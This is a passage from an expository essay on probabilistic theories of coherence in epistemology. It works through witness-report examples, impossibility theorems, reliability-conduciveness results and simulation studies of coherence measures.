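The Shogenji measure is 1.85 (0.05 / 0.3³) for the bakery reports and 2.22 (0.06 / 0.3³) for the hotel reports. The hotel reports are also more coherent by ordinary standards. If the suspects who fit one or two descriptions are spread evenly, 16 of the 30 who fit one hotel description also fit any given second one, compared with 5 of 30 for the bakery. Yet the hotel reports are less likely to be true unless the witnesses' reliability is low.

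| How much likelier each report is if true | Bakery reports all true | Hotel reports all true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 times (x = 0.3) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 2 times | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The individual priors are the same, but 30 suspects at the hotel fit two of the descriptions, so one mistaken witness is enough to confuse any of them with the robber. Nobody at the bakery is so easy to confuse with him. Meijs and Douven had not found a counterexample of this kind. They thought that also requiring both sets to contain the same number of reports might help against such cases, but these sets meet that condition.

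Huemer also held the prior probability of the whole set equal. Under that added condition, the order of two sets of three reports by probability can never reverse as reliability changes. If we raise the probability that exactly one content is false by some amount, the other conditions determine the remaining probabilities, and the denominator of the formula grows by that amount times x(1 − x)². This is always positive, so the set less likely to have exactly one false content is more probable at every level of reliability.

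With four reports, the order of the probabilities can again reverse as reliability changes. Suppose that two crimes each have 100 suspects and four witnesses, and that each witness's description fits 29 suspects. In the first case, 5 suspects fit all four descriptions, 48 fit exactly two, and 47 fit none. In the second, 5 fit all four, 8 fit exactly three, 72 fit exactly one, and 15 fit none. If each report is ten times as likely to be given when true as when false, the first set of reports is true with probability 0.91 and the second with probability 0.85. If each is only twice as likely, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.26. Any measure that ranks one set above the other is therefore wrong at some level of reliability. The overlap measure ranks the first set higher, at 0.09 against 0.06 for the second.

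The Shogenji measure avoids the mistake because it is 7.1 for both sets. But Huemer's full list requires every number used to calculate the measure to be equal for both sets, so they would always tie. Huemer's added condition therefore doesn't rule out counterexamples of Bovens and Hartmann's kind, and it leaves a defender of the Shogenji measure with no differences in coherence to compare.

### Schupbach's longer list

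Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, found conditions that guarantee the link for any number of reports, if we measure coherence as Shogenji did. He held equal the product of the individual priors, the reliability of the witnesses, and the probability of receiving all the reports. He included the last because reports that we expected to hear anyway should change our minds less. The proof needs only one form of Bayes's rule:

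P(all true | reports) = P(all true) × P(reports | all true) / P(reports)

Equal reliability makes the second factor the same for both sets, and the third condition makes the denominator the same. The posterior probability therefore increases with P(all true), and so does the Shogenji measure, because the product of the individual priors is equal. Schupbach wanted to show that Bovens and Hartmann's result depends on which things they held equal, and that they had given hardly any argument for their choice. He did not argue that his own list was the right one.

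Stefan Schubert objected in 2012 that no two sets could meet Schupbach's conditions and still differ in coherence. His example had two independent claims, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and witnesses who report a claim with probability 0.75 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. He then raised the probability that both claims are true from 0.25 to 0.375. To keep the two reports as likely to occur together as before, he had to lower each claim's prior to 0.375, which changed the product of the priors.

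Schupbach replied that one example cannot prove a general claim, and lowered the same probability to 0.17 instead. All his conditions then hold if the individual priors become about 0.29 and 0.87. The Shogenji measure falls from 1 to 0.68, and the posterior probability falls from 0.56 to 0.38.

Schupbach was right that coherence can vary under his conditions, but in his example it varies only because the individual priors move apart while their product stays the same. If we also hold each prior fixed, as Huemer wanted, Schubert's charge is correct for two reports. When witnesses have some credibility, raising j, the probability that both reports are true, also makes them more likely to give both reports.

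In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson says that disputing what to hold equal may be the least problematic way to resist the theorems. But he warns that each new condition makes it easier for a measure to be truth-conducive, and that adding enough of them makes the claim true by definition, a point he credits to Schubert. This is a fair criticism of Schupbach's list, under which coherence and posterior probability are both the prior probability of the whole set multiplied by a constant. It is less fair to the result for two reports with equal individual priors, which is a real theorem about witnesses, though a person's system of beliefs contains far more than two beliefs.

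Meijs and Douven also suggested changing the definition of reliability. One could define it, for instance, as the probability that a witness makes a report if it is true, ignoring how often she makes it when it is false. Shogenji had noted that this would leave open whether the impossibility results still hold. The definition seems to make matters worse for coherentists. A fire alarm that rings every day would count as perfectly reliable, because it rings on every day when there is a fire. Similarly, two witnesses who agree because they would say the same thing whatever happened could count as no less reliable than two careful ones, even though their perfectly coherent reports would give no evidence of what happened.

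### Where the reports come from

Gregory Wheeler argued in 2012 that conditional independence is the assumption that does the damage in Olsson's theorem. Wheeler and Scheines, in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, developed an alternative in which the effect of coherence depends on what caused the evidence to cohere. They used a murder case with characters from the board game Cluedo. The police suspect that Mrs White killed her employer, Dr Black, and have learned that he had recently inherited a fortune. They may now learn one more thing:

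- A newspaper has reported that Black is rich.
- Miss Scarlett says that White did it.
- White is bankrupt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black inherits with probability 0.1 and that White is bankrupt with probability 0.1, independently. White kills Black with probability 0.5 if both are true, 0.05 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is. The newspaper reports Black's wealth with probability 0.8 if he has inherited and 0.05 if he hasn't. Miss Scarlett accuses White with probability 0.5 if White is guilty and 0.1 if White is innocent. Learning only that Black has inherited raises the probability of White's guilt from 0.02 to 0.095.

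| Second piece of evidence | Shogenji measure of the pair | Probability that White did it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | 6.4 | 0.095 |
| Miss Scarlett's accusation | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| White's bankruptcy | 1 | 0.50 |

The most coherent pair is the least useful as evidence of White's guilt. The newspaper report fits the inheritance well because the inheritance caused it. That connection does not depend on whether White is guilty, so the report adds nothing once we know about the inheritance. Miss Scarlett's accusation fits the inheritance only because both are connected with White's guilt. The bankruptcy and the inheritance are unconnected, but together they give White a strong motive. Wheeler and Scheines proved that if the causes are as described and each piece of evidence counts against White by itself, the accusation must add more than the newspaper report, whatever the probabilities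 are. Whether the bankruptcy adds more than the accusation depends on the probabilities.

They suggested a ratio that Wheeler had called focused correlation, which is the Shogenji measure of the evidence given the hypothesis, divided by its ordinary Shogenji measure. For the three pairs it is 0.34, 0.79 and 1.22, which is the right order. But the ratio simplifies to P(H | E1, E2) × P(H) / (P(H | E1) × P(H | E2)), where H is the hypothesis, so it already contains the posterior probability we wanted to know, P(H | E1, E2). If the second pieces of evidence are equally strong by themselves, a higher ratio means a higher posterior probability.

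Wheeler and Scheines also argued that conditional independence was a bad starting point. If two reports about White's guilt are independent given whether she did it, they are connected only through her guilt, and the strength of that connection depends entirely on how good each report is. Two pairs of equally good and equally common reports must then be equally coherent. Since coherence can't vary while the quality and frequency of the reports stay the same, we can't learn what difference coherence makes.

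This diagnosis fits Olsson's case, in which two witnesses say the same thing, better than it fits Bovens and Hartmann's. Wheeler and Scheines were writing about how strongly the reports themselves are associated. Bovens and Hartmann measured the coherence of the reports' contents, and the contents of the harbour and museum reports differ greatly in coherence although all the witnesses are independent and equally reliable.

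More generally, replacing conditional independence with a weaker condition does not remove a counterexample. Huemer, for example, required only that the second witness be more likely to agree with the first if the first is right than if the first is wrong. Independent witnesses with some credibility meet this condition, so a coherentist's claim still has to cover them. The coherentist could avoid the counterexample only by excluding independent witnesses from the comparison, which would be strange because Lewis and BonJour both treated them as the best case for coherence.

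The causal approach seems better at explaining when coherence is good evidence than at supporting the claim that more coherence is always better. It is also demanding for a coherentist, who would need justified beliefs about what causes her other beliefs. Wheeler and Scheines quote a 2002 passage in which BonJour described a kind of coherentist justification that appeals to the belief that beliefs "caused in this special way" are generally true. This brings causes into the system, but only as something the person believes, and she could be wrong about them.

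### One witness who repeats herself

Both theorems assume the Content Determination Thesis, that coherence depends only on the content of what people report. Huemer objects that two sets of reports can have the same content but differ in coherence. If one witness tells an unlikely story several times, the repetition makes her testimony no more coherent. But if several witnesses tell the same story without having spoken to each other, their reports seem impressively coherent.

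Huemer concluded that a coherentist must say either that the repeated story is less coherent than the independent ones, which means rejecting the thesis, or that coherence does not always provide justification. If she says the latter, a proof that coherence sometimes fails to make reports more probable should not worry her.

Olsson appeals to intuition, and he also replies that the thesis is part of almost all work that treats agreeing witnesses as the typical example of coherence. He thinks giving it up would raise Ewing's 1934 worry that one can save coherentism only by depriving it of almost all its significance.

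An appeal to what most writers assume is a weak argument, but Olsson could give a better reply. A coherentist can say that the repeated story is just as coherent as the independent ones, but that its coherence doesn't make it more probable because the reports are not independent. She can still claim that coherence makes reports more probable when other things, including independence, are equal. The theorems are about that claim, so she has reason to worry about them.

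Even if Huemer is right that reports from separate sources are more coherent than repeated ones, his example doesn't affect the proofs. The harbour and museum witnesses are all separate, so his point gives us no reason to change the coherence of either set. To block the proof, coherence would have to change with the witnesses' reliability, so that the harbour reports were more coherent than the museum reports when the witnesses were poor and less coherent when they were good. Nothing about repetition suggests this. Adopting it only to avoid the theorem would mean adjusting coherence to match the probability of truth, which would again make the link between the two true by definition.

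### Coherence without probability

Huemer also doubted that probabilities capture everything coherence involves. BonJour and others held that coherence consists partly of explanatory connections, which may not reduce to probabilities. Huemer allowed that Olsson could reply that his theorem applies to mutual support, which is at least one important form of coherence.

The most developed alternative is Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which says that the best view satisfies the most constraints, with more important constraints counting for more. One kind of constraint is to accept or reject an explanation together with what it explains. Another applies to two claims that contradict each other or compete as explanations, and it is to accept one and reject the other. Suppose the police have found fingerprints, seen a limp on a recording, and measured footprints. Steve's guilt would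 explain all three, Martin's would explain only the limp and the footprints, and only one of them can be guilty. If we accept the three observations and give each explanation a weight of 1 and the contradiction a weight of 3, accepting only Steve's guilt scores 6, accepting only Martin's scores 5, accepting both scores 5, and rejecting both scores 0.

| Verdict | Explanations satisfied | Contradiction respected | Total |
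|---|---|---|---|
| Steve did it, Martin didn't | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Martin did it, Steve didn't | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both did it | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither did it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thagard used computer models, including neural networks, to solve larger problems of this kind. Under his principles, similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence also cohere, coherence is lower the more hypotheses an explanation needs, and descriptions of observations have some acceptability of their own. Olsson concludes that the theory is a form of weak foundationalism, not pure coherentism.

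According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Poston argued in 2021 that BonJour's claim about witnesses is provably false only because of the probabilistic framework, and that Thagard's theory does not have the same consequence. An example might show how. Suppose one witness says that Smith, one of ten suspects, committed the crime. She may have seen him do it or made it up. Either would explain her report, and we may have no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. If a second witness independently names Smith, his guilt explains both reports, whereas the alternative requires that both witnesses made up their reports and happened to name the same man. By Thagard's principles the first explanation is more coherent, so we accept that Smith did it, although neither report alone would have led us to accept it.

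This is close to what BonJour said, but it doesn't show that worthless reports can become valuable by agreeing. If a single report leaves us with no more reason to think Smith is guilty than to think the report was invented, it has presumably raised the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to about 0.5, so it already had individual credibility. This change is lost in a theory that only sorts claims into accepted and rejected. A defender could refuse to translate the tie into a probability, but she would then have to explain the connection between acceptance and truth another way.

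Thagard has argued that explanatory coherence leads to approximate truth when explanations describe causal mechanisms. To establish this, he would need to show that the claims his method accepts are usually at least approximately true, and to do so without relying on how well that idea coheres with his other beliefs. The success of modern science is some evidence for his view, though the long success of Ptolemy's astronomy is some evidence against it.

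How often a method leads to true beliefs is a question about probability, even if the method does not use probability. The father's two children were far more likely to be right when they agreed about a leak than when they agreed about a snake, although the explanatory connections are the same. Thagard could add the father's background belief that snakes hardly ever get into the house, but the weights in the model would then have to reflect how rare snakes are and how reliable the children are. A theory of explanatory coherence that left out these facts would often accept the wrong claims, and one that included them would need much of what the probabilistic theories already contain.

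Meijs and Douven suggested that the probabilities a person assigns to claims may depend partly on her judgements of coherence, rather than the other way round. People often find it easier to judge how well some claims fit together than how probable it is that they are all true. On this view, coherence is truth-conducive for a person if the combinations of claims that she considers more probable because they cohere are true more often than the others. The theorems do not rule this out, because it depends on what people and the world are like. Meijs and Douven did not claim that it is true of anyone, and they were unsure how one would find out.

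Meijs and Douven mention some evidence that coherence influences people's probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues gave people a short description of a woman named Linda and asked them to rank several statements about her by probability. More than 80% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". Meijs and Douven suggest that people may have been responding to how well the two claims fit together. If so, the fit led most of them to a judgement that cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

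## Weaker links between coherence and truth

People rely on agreement all the time, and this usually seems sensible, so it is puzzling that no informative measure of coherence passes the strict test. Jurors, for example, rely on agreement when reaching a verdict, according to several psychological studies reviewed in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson 2013). According to Pennington and Hastie, jurors turn the evidence into stories and choose the one that accounts for most of it and is most coherent. Lagnado and Harvey argue that people faced with conflicting evidence first sort it into coherent groups. In other experiments, witnesses who contradicted themselves lost credibility, and inconsistency led to fewer convictions.

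Despite the theorems, jurors could be right to care about coherence if it shows that the witnesses are reliable, or if the more coherent story is usually the more probable one.

### Agreement as evidence of reliability

In *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, Olsson and Schubert (2007) proposed that coherence is linked to the reliability of the witnesses and not directly to the truth of what they say. They called a measure of coherence reliability-conducive if a higher degree of coherence makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable, other things being equal. The main factor held equal is how likely each witness is to be reliable given her own report alone.

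They applied the idea to Olsson's model of two witnesses who both name Smith, in which an unreliable witness picks a suspect at random.

| Initial chance that a witness is reliable | Number of suspects | Chance that she is reliable after both name Smith | Probability that Smith did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

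The ranking of the two cases by how likely the testimony is to be true can reverse, as in Olsson's proof, but agreement on one of ten suspects is always better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than agreement on one of two. To see why, let h be the prior probability that Smith did it, and r the initial probability that a witness is reliable.

1. One report by itself says nothing about reliability. A reliable witness names Smith only if he is guilty, which has probability h, and an unreliable one also names him with probability h.
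2. If the first witness is reliable, Smith is guilty, so the second witness names him with probability r + (1 − r)h. If the first witness was guessing, her report is no evidence about Smith, and the second names him with probability h.
3. The second report therefore multiplies the odds that the first witness is reliable by (r + (1 − r)h) / h, which equals 1 + r(1/h − 1).

When two witnesses agree completely, 1/h is the Shogenji measure, so the multiplier rises with that measure for any value of r. Olsson and Schubert found that the Shogenji measure and several measures built by Douven and Meijs's recipe are reliability-conducive in this case. Others are not, except perhaps trivially. The overlap measure, for example, gives every pair of fully agreeing witnesses the same score. Schubert (2011), in *Coherence and Reliability*, tested the measures in several simple kinds of case and found that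 only the Shogenji measure was reliability-conducive in all of them. He concluded that it is a fruitful way to define coherence.

The link is useful mainly for judging what the witnesses say next. Suppose each witness initially has a 0.1 chance of being reliable. If they agree that Smith, one of ten suspects, is guilty, he is probably still innocent. But if one of them then makes an unrelated claim with a prior probability of 0.1, that claim is true with probability 0.26. The probability would be 0.20 if they had agreed on one of two suspects, and 0.19 with no earlier agreement.

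The result does not support BonJour's idea that worthless reports can gain credibility by agreeing. If r is zero, the multiplier is 1, so agreement leaves the witnesses as unreliable as before.

### Why the link to reliability is not general

Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no informative measure is reliability-conducive when witnesses may say different things. One of his proofs compares three unrelated reports with three that support each other in pairs but cannot all be true. For example, suppose that one of twelve equally likely suspects committed a theft, and three witnesses say "Smith or Jones", "Jones or Brown" and "Smith or Brown". Any two of these reports share a name, but no suspect is named in all three.

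| Initial chance that a witness is reliable | After three unrelated reports | After the three reports about the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

If we expect few of the witnesses to be reliable, their partial agreement suggests that two of them may be, but if we expect nearly all of them to be reliable, it shows that at least one is not. A measure that ranks either set as more coherent is therefore wrong under one of these two expectations. Ranking the sets as equally coherent would avoid this mistake, but by Schubert's theorem, only an uninformative measure can avoid every such mistake.

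Schubert and Olsson later found that if the witnesses' reliabilities are independent of each other, the probability of reliability depends only on how likely each witness is to be reliable given her own report, and on the Shogenji measures of the whole set of reports and of every smaller group within it. A witness is more likely to be reliable when groups that include her report are coherent, and less likely when groups that leave it out are coherent.

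For example, suppose that Ann names Jones as the culprit, that there are ten equally likely suspects, and that each witness has an initial chance of 0.6 of being reliable. If one other witness names Smith, the chance that Ann is reliable falls to 0.38. If two others name Smith, it falls to 0.05. Most of this further drop is due to the agreement between the other two.

This helps to explain why the link holds only when everyone says the same thing. When they do, the coherence of smaller groups of reports rises and falls with that of the whole set. In the theft case, every pair of reports is coherent but the whole set is inconsistent, so no single number can capture what the reports show about the witnesses.

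### When all the reports come from one person

The link becomes general again if the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable. Schubert and Olsson proved that the Shogenji measure is then reliability-conducive, whether or not the reports have the same content. Their model, adapted from Bovens and Hartmann, can naturally be applied to a single informant who makes several statements. If a reliable informant reports whatever is true, and an unreliable one makes each statement with a probability equal to that statement's prior probability, the reports multiply the odds that the informant is reliable by the Shogenji measure.

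Suppose that one informant, who has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, gives all three descriptions of the harbour robber. The Shogenji measure of these descriptions is 2.2, so the chance that he is reliable rises to 0.69. For the museum robber, the measure is 0.69, so the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

Here coherence also indicates truth. If the informant is reliable, all three descriptions are true; if not, the probability that they are all true remains 0.05. The probability that all three are true is therefore 0.70 for the harbour and 0.44 for the museum. When two sets have the same prior probability, the one with the higher Shogenji measure is always more probable given the informant's statements, whatever the initial probability that the informant is reliable. Bovens and Hartmann's reversal depended on some witnesses being right while others were wrong, which cannot happen with a reliable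 informant.

This helps the coherentist less than it may seem to. All of a person's memories come from one person, but they are rarely all good or all bad. More importantly, the model assumes that an unreliable informant makes each statement without regard to the others, whereas a competent liar makes his statements fit together. If he would produce a coherent story whether or not it was true, its coherence is no evidence either way about his reliability. Likewise, false memories tend to fit what a person already believes.

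On this argument, a reliabilist would treat coherence as evidence that a person's beliefs are justified by the reliable processes that produced them, whereas coherentists wanted coherence itself to justify beliefs. Schubert also argued that a believer needs a firm grasp of her own reliability to estimate how coherent her beliefs are, and he thought this was a problem for the coherence theory.

### What coherence does for a single belief

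In *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, Roche defends a much weaker claim about truth. If all we know about a person is that she believes some proposition p, then learning that her beliefs are coherent makes p more probable. Roche does not claim that this makes p probable, or that more coherence would raise its probability further.

1. If p is true, it is more likely that all her beliefs are true, because a false p would have ruled that out.
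2. If all her beliefs are true, they are consistent. So the truth of p makes it more likely that they are consistent.
3. Coherent beliefs have to be consistent. So the truth of p also makes it more likely that they are coherent.
4. Support always runs in both directions. If the truth of p makes coherence more likely, coherence makes p more likely.

The second and third steps need care, because support does not always pass along a chain. Being a heart makes a card more likely to be red, and being red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche had proved elsewhere that support does pass along the chain if the first proposition does not count against the last once we know whether the middle one is true.

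He therefore needs two assumptions. Among people who have at least one false belief, those who are right about p must be at least as likely as the rest to have consistent beliefs. Among people with consistent beliefs, those who are right about p must be at least as likely as the rest to have coherent ones. Both assumptions are plausible for an ordinary belief, but neither is a theorem. The argument also does not cover a careful author who believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, since that belief makes it impossible for all her beliefs to be true.

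Roche gives two sets of probabilities that satisfy all his conditions.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of p | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Given that her beliefs are consistent | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Given that they are coherent | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first example, coherence raises the probability of p no more than consistency does, and in the second, only slightly more. Roche proved that, under his assumptions, coherence never raises it less than consistency does.

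Coherence can raise the probability of truth, as many coherentists have said, but he thought they should not take much comfort in the result. The same reasoning shows that consistency raises the probability of a belief, and no coherentist thinks that consistency is enough for justification. The reasoning even seems to apply to the property of having consistent beliefs whose total number is prime, which nobody would base a theory of justification on. The result may also change when we know more about the person, such as how reliable she is.

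BonJour said that a coherent system is approximately true. This suggests another weaker claim, that more coherent reports contain more truths on average, even if they are less likely to all be true. We can test this with the harbour and museum reports. If each report is ten times as likely when true as when false, we should expect 2.59 of the three harbour reports to be true and 2.56 of the museum reports. The harbour reports are more coherent, so the claim holds here, although they are less likely to all be true. But if each report is only 1.5 times as likely when true, the figures are 1.30 for the harbour and 1.43 for the museum. So this claim isn't true in general either, at least if we can compare the two sets even though each museum description fits more suspects to begin with.

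### Passing evidence from one claim to another

Coherence can also matter when we already have evidence for one of several claims. Evidence that supports each part of a theory doesn't always support the whole. In *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, Dietrich and Moretti (2005) imagine that Anne has two lovers, Peter and Sam, who don't know about each other. Suppose the theory is that both men were at yesterday's party. Learning that Anne was there makes it more likely that Peter was there and more likely that Sam was, but less likely that both were, because Anne would never have gone to a party with both of them.

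Dietrich and Moretti proved that this cannot happen if the claims are coherent enough. Suppose that evidence E supports a claim H. Then E also supports every other claim in a set that contains H, and the claim that they are all true, if the overlap of the set is at least:

1 / (1 + P(E | H) − P(E))

The idea behind the proof is fairly simple for two claims, H and G. The margin by which E supports H is P(E and H) − P(E) × P(H). Replacing H with G can shrink this margin only because of cases in which exactly one of the claims is true, and by less than the total probability of those cases. If they are rare enough, the margin stays positive, so E supports G too. A large overlap between H and G guarantees that they are rare.

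Dietrich and Moretti's example is the theory that the continents drift. In the 1960s geologists found stripes of alternating magnetic polarity on the ocean floor, which strongly supported the theory. They also took the stripes to support the hypothesis that the climate of the continents had varied over geological time. Dietrich and Moretti suppose that the stripes had a probability of 0.9 if the continents drift and 0.3 overall. The threshold for the overlap of the two hypotheses is then 1 / 1.6, or 0.625, and the stripes supported both if the overlap was at least that large.

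For pairs of claims, Fitelson's measure also has such a threshold, which is about 0.89 in the example if continental drift had a prior probability of 0.2. The Shogenji measure has no such threshold, as an example shows. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and we find evidence that Steve did it. This supports the claim that Steve or Martin did it. On the Shogenji measure, that claim and the claim that Martin did it have a coherence of 5, the highest value any claim can have when paired with "Steve or Martin". But the evidence makes it less likely that Martin did it.

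The measure that best indicates reliability therefore fails here, while the overlap measure does well, even though it doesn't indicate reliability when witnesses agree. This fits the view that coherence has several aspects. Agreement in content lets evidence for one claim support another, and striking agreement is evidence about how reliable the witnesses are.

The threshold is high when the evidence is weak. If learning that H is true would raise the probability of E by only 0.05, the overlap has to be above 0.95. Dietrich and Moretti point out that high coherence is sufficient but not necessary for passing on support. Evidence often supports a second claim only because it supports the first, and then any positive connection between the two claims is enough, a result they credit to Shogenji. Suppose the stripes are evidence about the climate only through continental drift, and the climate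 varied with probability 0.9 if the continents drift and 0.3 if they don't. The stripes raise the probability of drift from 0.2 to 0.6, which raises the probability of a varying climate from 0.42 to 0.66, even though the overlap of the two hypotheses is only 0.41.

Someone who knew all the probabilities could check directly whether the evidence supported the second hypothesis. Dietrich and Moretti assume that people often don't know them, but can see that two hypotheses fit together closely. In *Ways in which coherence is confirmation conducive*, Moretti (2007) adds two properties about gathering evidence and shows that the same coherence measures have them.

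These theorems establish a connection between coherence and support, and scientists seem to use it. But the support must first come from something other than coherence. A sceptic who doubts that memory or observation is ever evidence will not grant that E supports H, however well H coheres with other claims.

### Why coherence seems to lead to truth

If coherence has so little to do with truth in general, why does it seem to matter so much? Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, offers an explanation based on a simple model. In the model, once we fix the prior probability of a hypothesis and how each piece of evidence is related to it, the relations among the pieces of evidence make no difference to the hypothesis's probability. But pieces of evidence that are each strongly connected with the hypothesis also tend to be connected with one another, so their coherence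 can appear to make the hypothesis more probable.

For example, suppose the prior probability that Smith is guilty is 0.1, and two independent witnesses may accuse him. The table compares a pair of good witnesses with a pair of poor ones.

| | Good witnesses | Poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each accuses Smith if he is guilty | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that each accuses him if he is innocent | 0.2 | 0.2 |
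| Chance of the second accusation before the first | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Chance of the second accusation after the first | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Probability that he is guilty after both | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The good witnesses' accusations are more closely connected than the poor witnesses', and they also make Smith's guilt more probable. But we can work out how probable it is without knowing about the connection, because each good witness multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and each poor one by 2.

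Shogenji concluded that this defeats coherentism, because coherence plays no independent part in supporting the hypothesis. He seems right that coherence adds nothing for someone who already knows how good the evidence is, but most of us don't know this. Someone who notices over the years that two acquaintances make the same accusations far more often than they would by chance, and who is sure that they don't talk to each other, has learned that both are responding to something, which might be the truth or a shared prejudice.

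### How often coherence gets it right

Coherence may be worth relying on even if it sometimes misleads. Staffan Angere defined a degree of truth-conduciveness, which measures how useful coherence is as a rule of thumb for someone with only partial knowledge of the probabilities. According to Schubert and Olsson, his extensive computer simulations showed a significant positive correlation between coherence and likelihood of truth. They add that coherence is a useful guide as long as it is easier to judge than truth.

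Angere's comparison of the measures is less encouraging for the coherentist. One of the candidates he included was the prior probability that all the claims are true. He found that when people know very little, all the candidates, including this one, are about equally good. Such people might therefore do as well by asking how likely the claims were in the first place. The measures differ more when people know more, and they do not all apply in the same situations.

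How often the more coherent set of reports is also the more probable one depends on which cases we count. All six of the measures compared earlier rank the harbour reports as more coherent than the museum reports, but the harbour reports are more likely to be true only if each report is less than five times as likely when true as when false. Let x again be the probability of a report if it is false divided by its probability if it is true, so that this condition holds when x is above 0.2. If we choose x at random between 0 and 1, the more coherent set is also the more probable in 80% of cases. If we choose only witnesses reliable enough to have an x below 0.2, it never is. Neither figure is the actual success rate of coherence, and to find that we would need to know what sorts of witnesses and stories people meet.

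Hartmann and Trpin used simulations to ask a different question, which is how well coherence separates sets of claims that are all true from sets that contain a falsehood. Each simulated case went roughly as follows:

1. The computer created up to 100 possible worlds and gave them random probabilities.
2. It made up between two and seven claims, each true in a random selection of the worlds.
3. It made up a piece of evidence for each claim in the same way, and chose the actual world at random from those in which all the evidence was true.
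4. It kept the case only if each piece of evidence made its claim more probable.
5. It calculated how coherent the claims were and checked whether they were all true in the actual world.

They fixed the prior probability that all the claims were true at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and ran 100 batches of 100 cases for each combination of settings. They scored each measure by a standard statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen true set is more coherent than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 would mean coherence separates true sets from false ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

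Hartmann and Trpin tested four measures of coherence: the overlap measure, Meijs's average of overlaps, the measure of Koscholke and colleagues, and their own. All four did better than guessing. The differences between them were not significant for sets of two, three or four claims. For larger sets, the last two measures did about equally well and clearly better than the others. With seven claims, Hartmann and Trpin's measure needs only two overlaps, while Koscholke and colleagues' needs 966.

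Hartmann and Trpin concluded that coherence is probably "our best available guide to truth" when we lack more direct evidence. In *Coherence of Information* (2023), a shorter account of the simulations, they add that the success of the other measures counts in favour of coherentism more generally.

Hartmann and Trpin's simulations support only a limited conclusion, because they compared measures of coherence with one another and with guessing, but not with any other guide to truth. They also left out the measures of Shogenji, Fitelson, and Douven and Meijs, so they don't show that Hartmann and Trpin's measure is better than those. And because the evidence was always true and always favoured the claims, the claims were already connected to the truth before anyone measured their coherence. Hartmann and Trpin acknowledge that they required such evidence because fairy tales are coherent too,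 and they say that their results might persuade a mild sceptic but not a determined one.

It is also unclear how well results from randomly generated cases apply to real beliefs. Laws and causes connect real claims about penguins and birds, or about guns and robberies, whereas claims drawn at random are connected only by accident. As the procedure is described, a world with a high probability is also no more likely to be the actual one than a world with a low probability. In Hartmann and Trpin's printed example, the actual world has a probability of 0.04, while two others have 0.22 and 0.28. If a person's probabilities are a good guide to what happens, coherence might do better than in the simulations, or the advantage of one measure over another might change.

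### How people judge coherence

Another way to choose among the measures is to ask which matches people's judgements. Hartmann and Trpin cite experiments by Harris and Hahn (2009) and by Koscholke and Jekel (2017), but think the results are too diverse to show how we ought to measure coherence. They also point out that it is controversial to infer how people should reason from how they do reason.

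Experiments can still help to show whether people use coherence sensibly. Brewer and colleagues, whose work Schubert and Olsson describe, found that a witness seems more credible if her statements agree with other people's, but that agreement among her own statements matters more. In models of reliability, self-contradiction also lowers credibility more than contradiction by someone else. Suppose that a witness has an initial chance of 0.6 of being wholly reliable. If another witness with the same initial chance contradicts her about which of ten suspects was guilty, her chance falls to 0.38. If she contradicts herself, it falls to zero, because a wholly reliable witness never says anything false. Real witnesses are not so simple, and an honest one may correct herself, but it seems reasonable for jurors to treat self-contradiction as more serious than disagreement with another witness.

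Schubert and Olsson think that the Shogenji measure suits the way jurors choose between stories. Pennington and Hastie had listed coherence and the amount of evidence a story covers as separate considerations. The Shogenji measure combines them, since it rises as more witnesses say the same thing. But it doesn't change when a story also accounts for a fact that has no connection with the rest, even though a juror might well prefer the story that leaves less unexplained.
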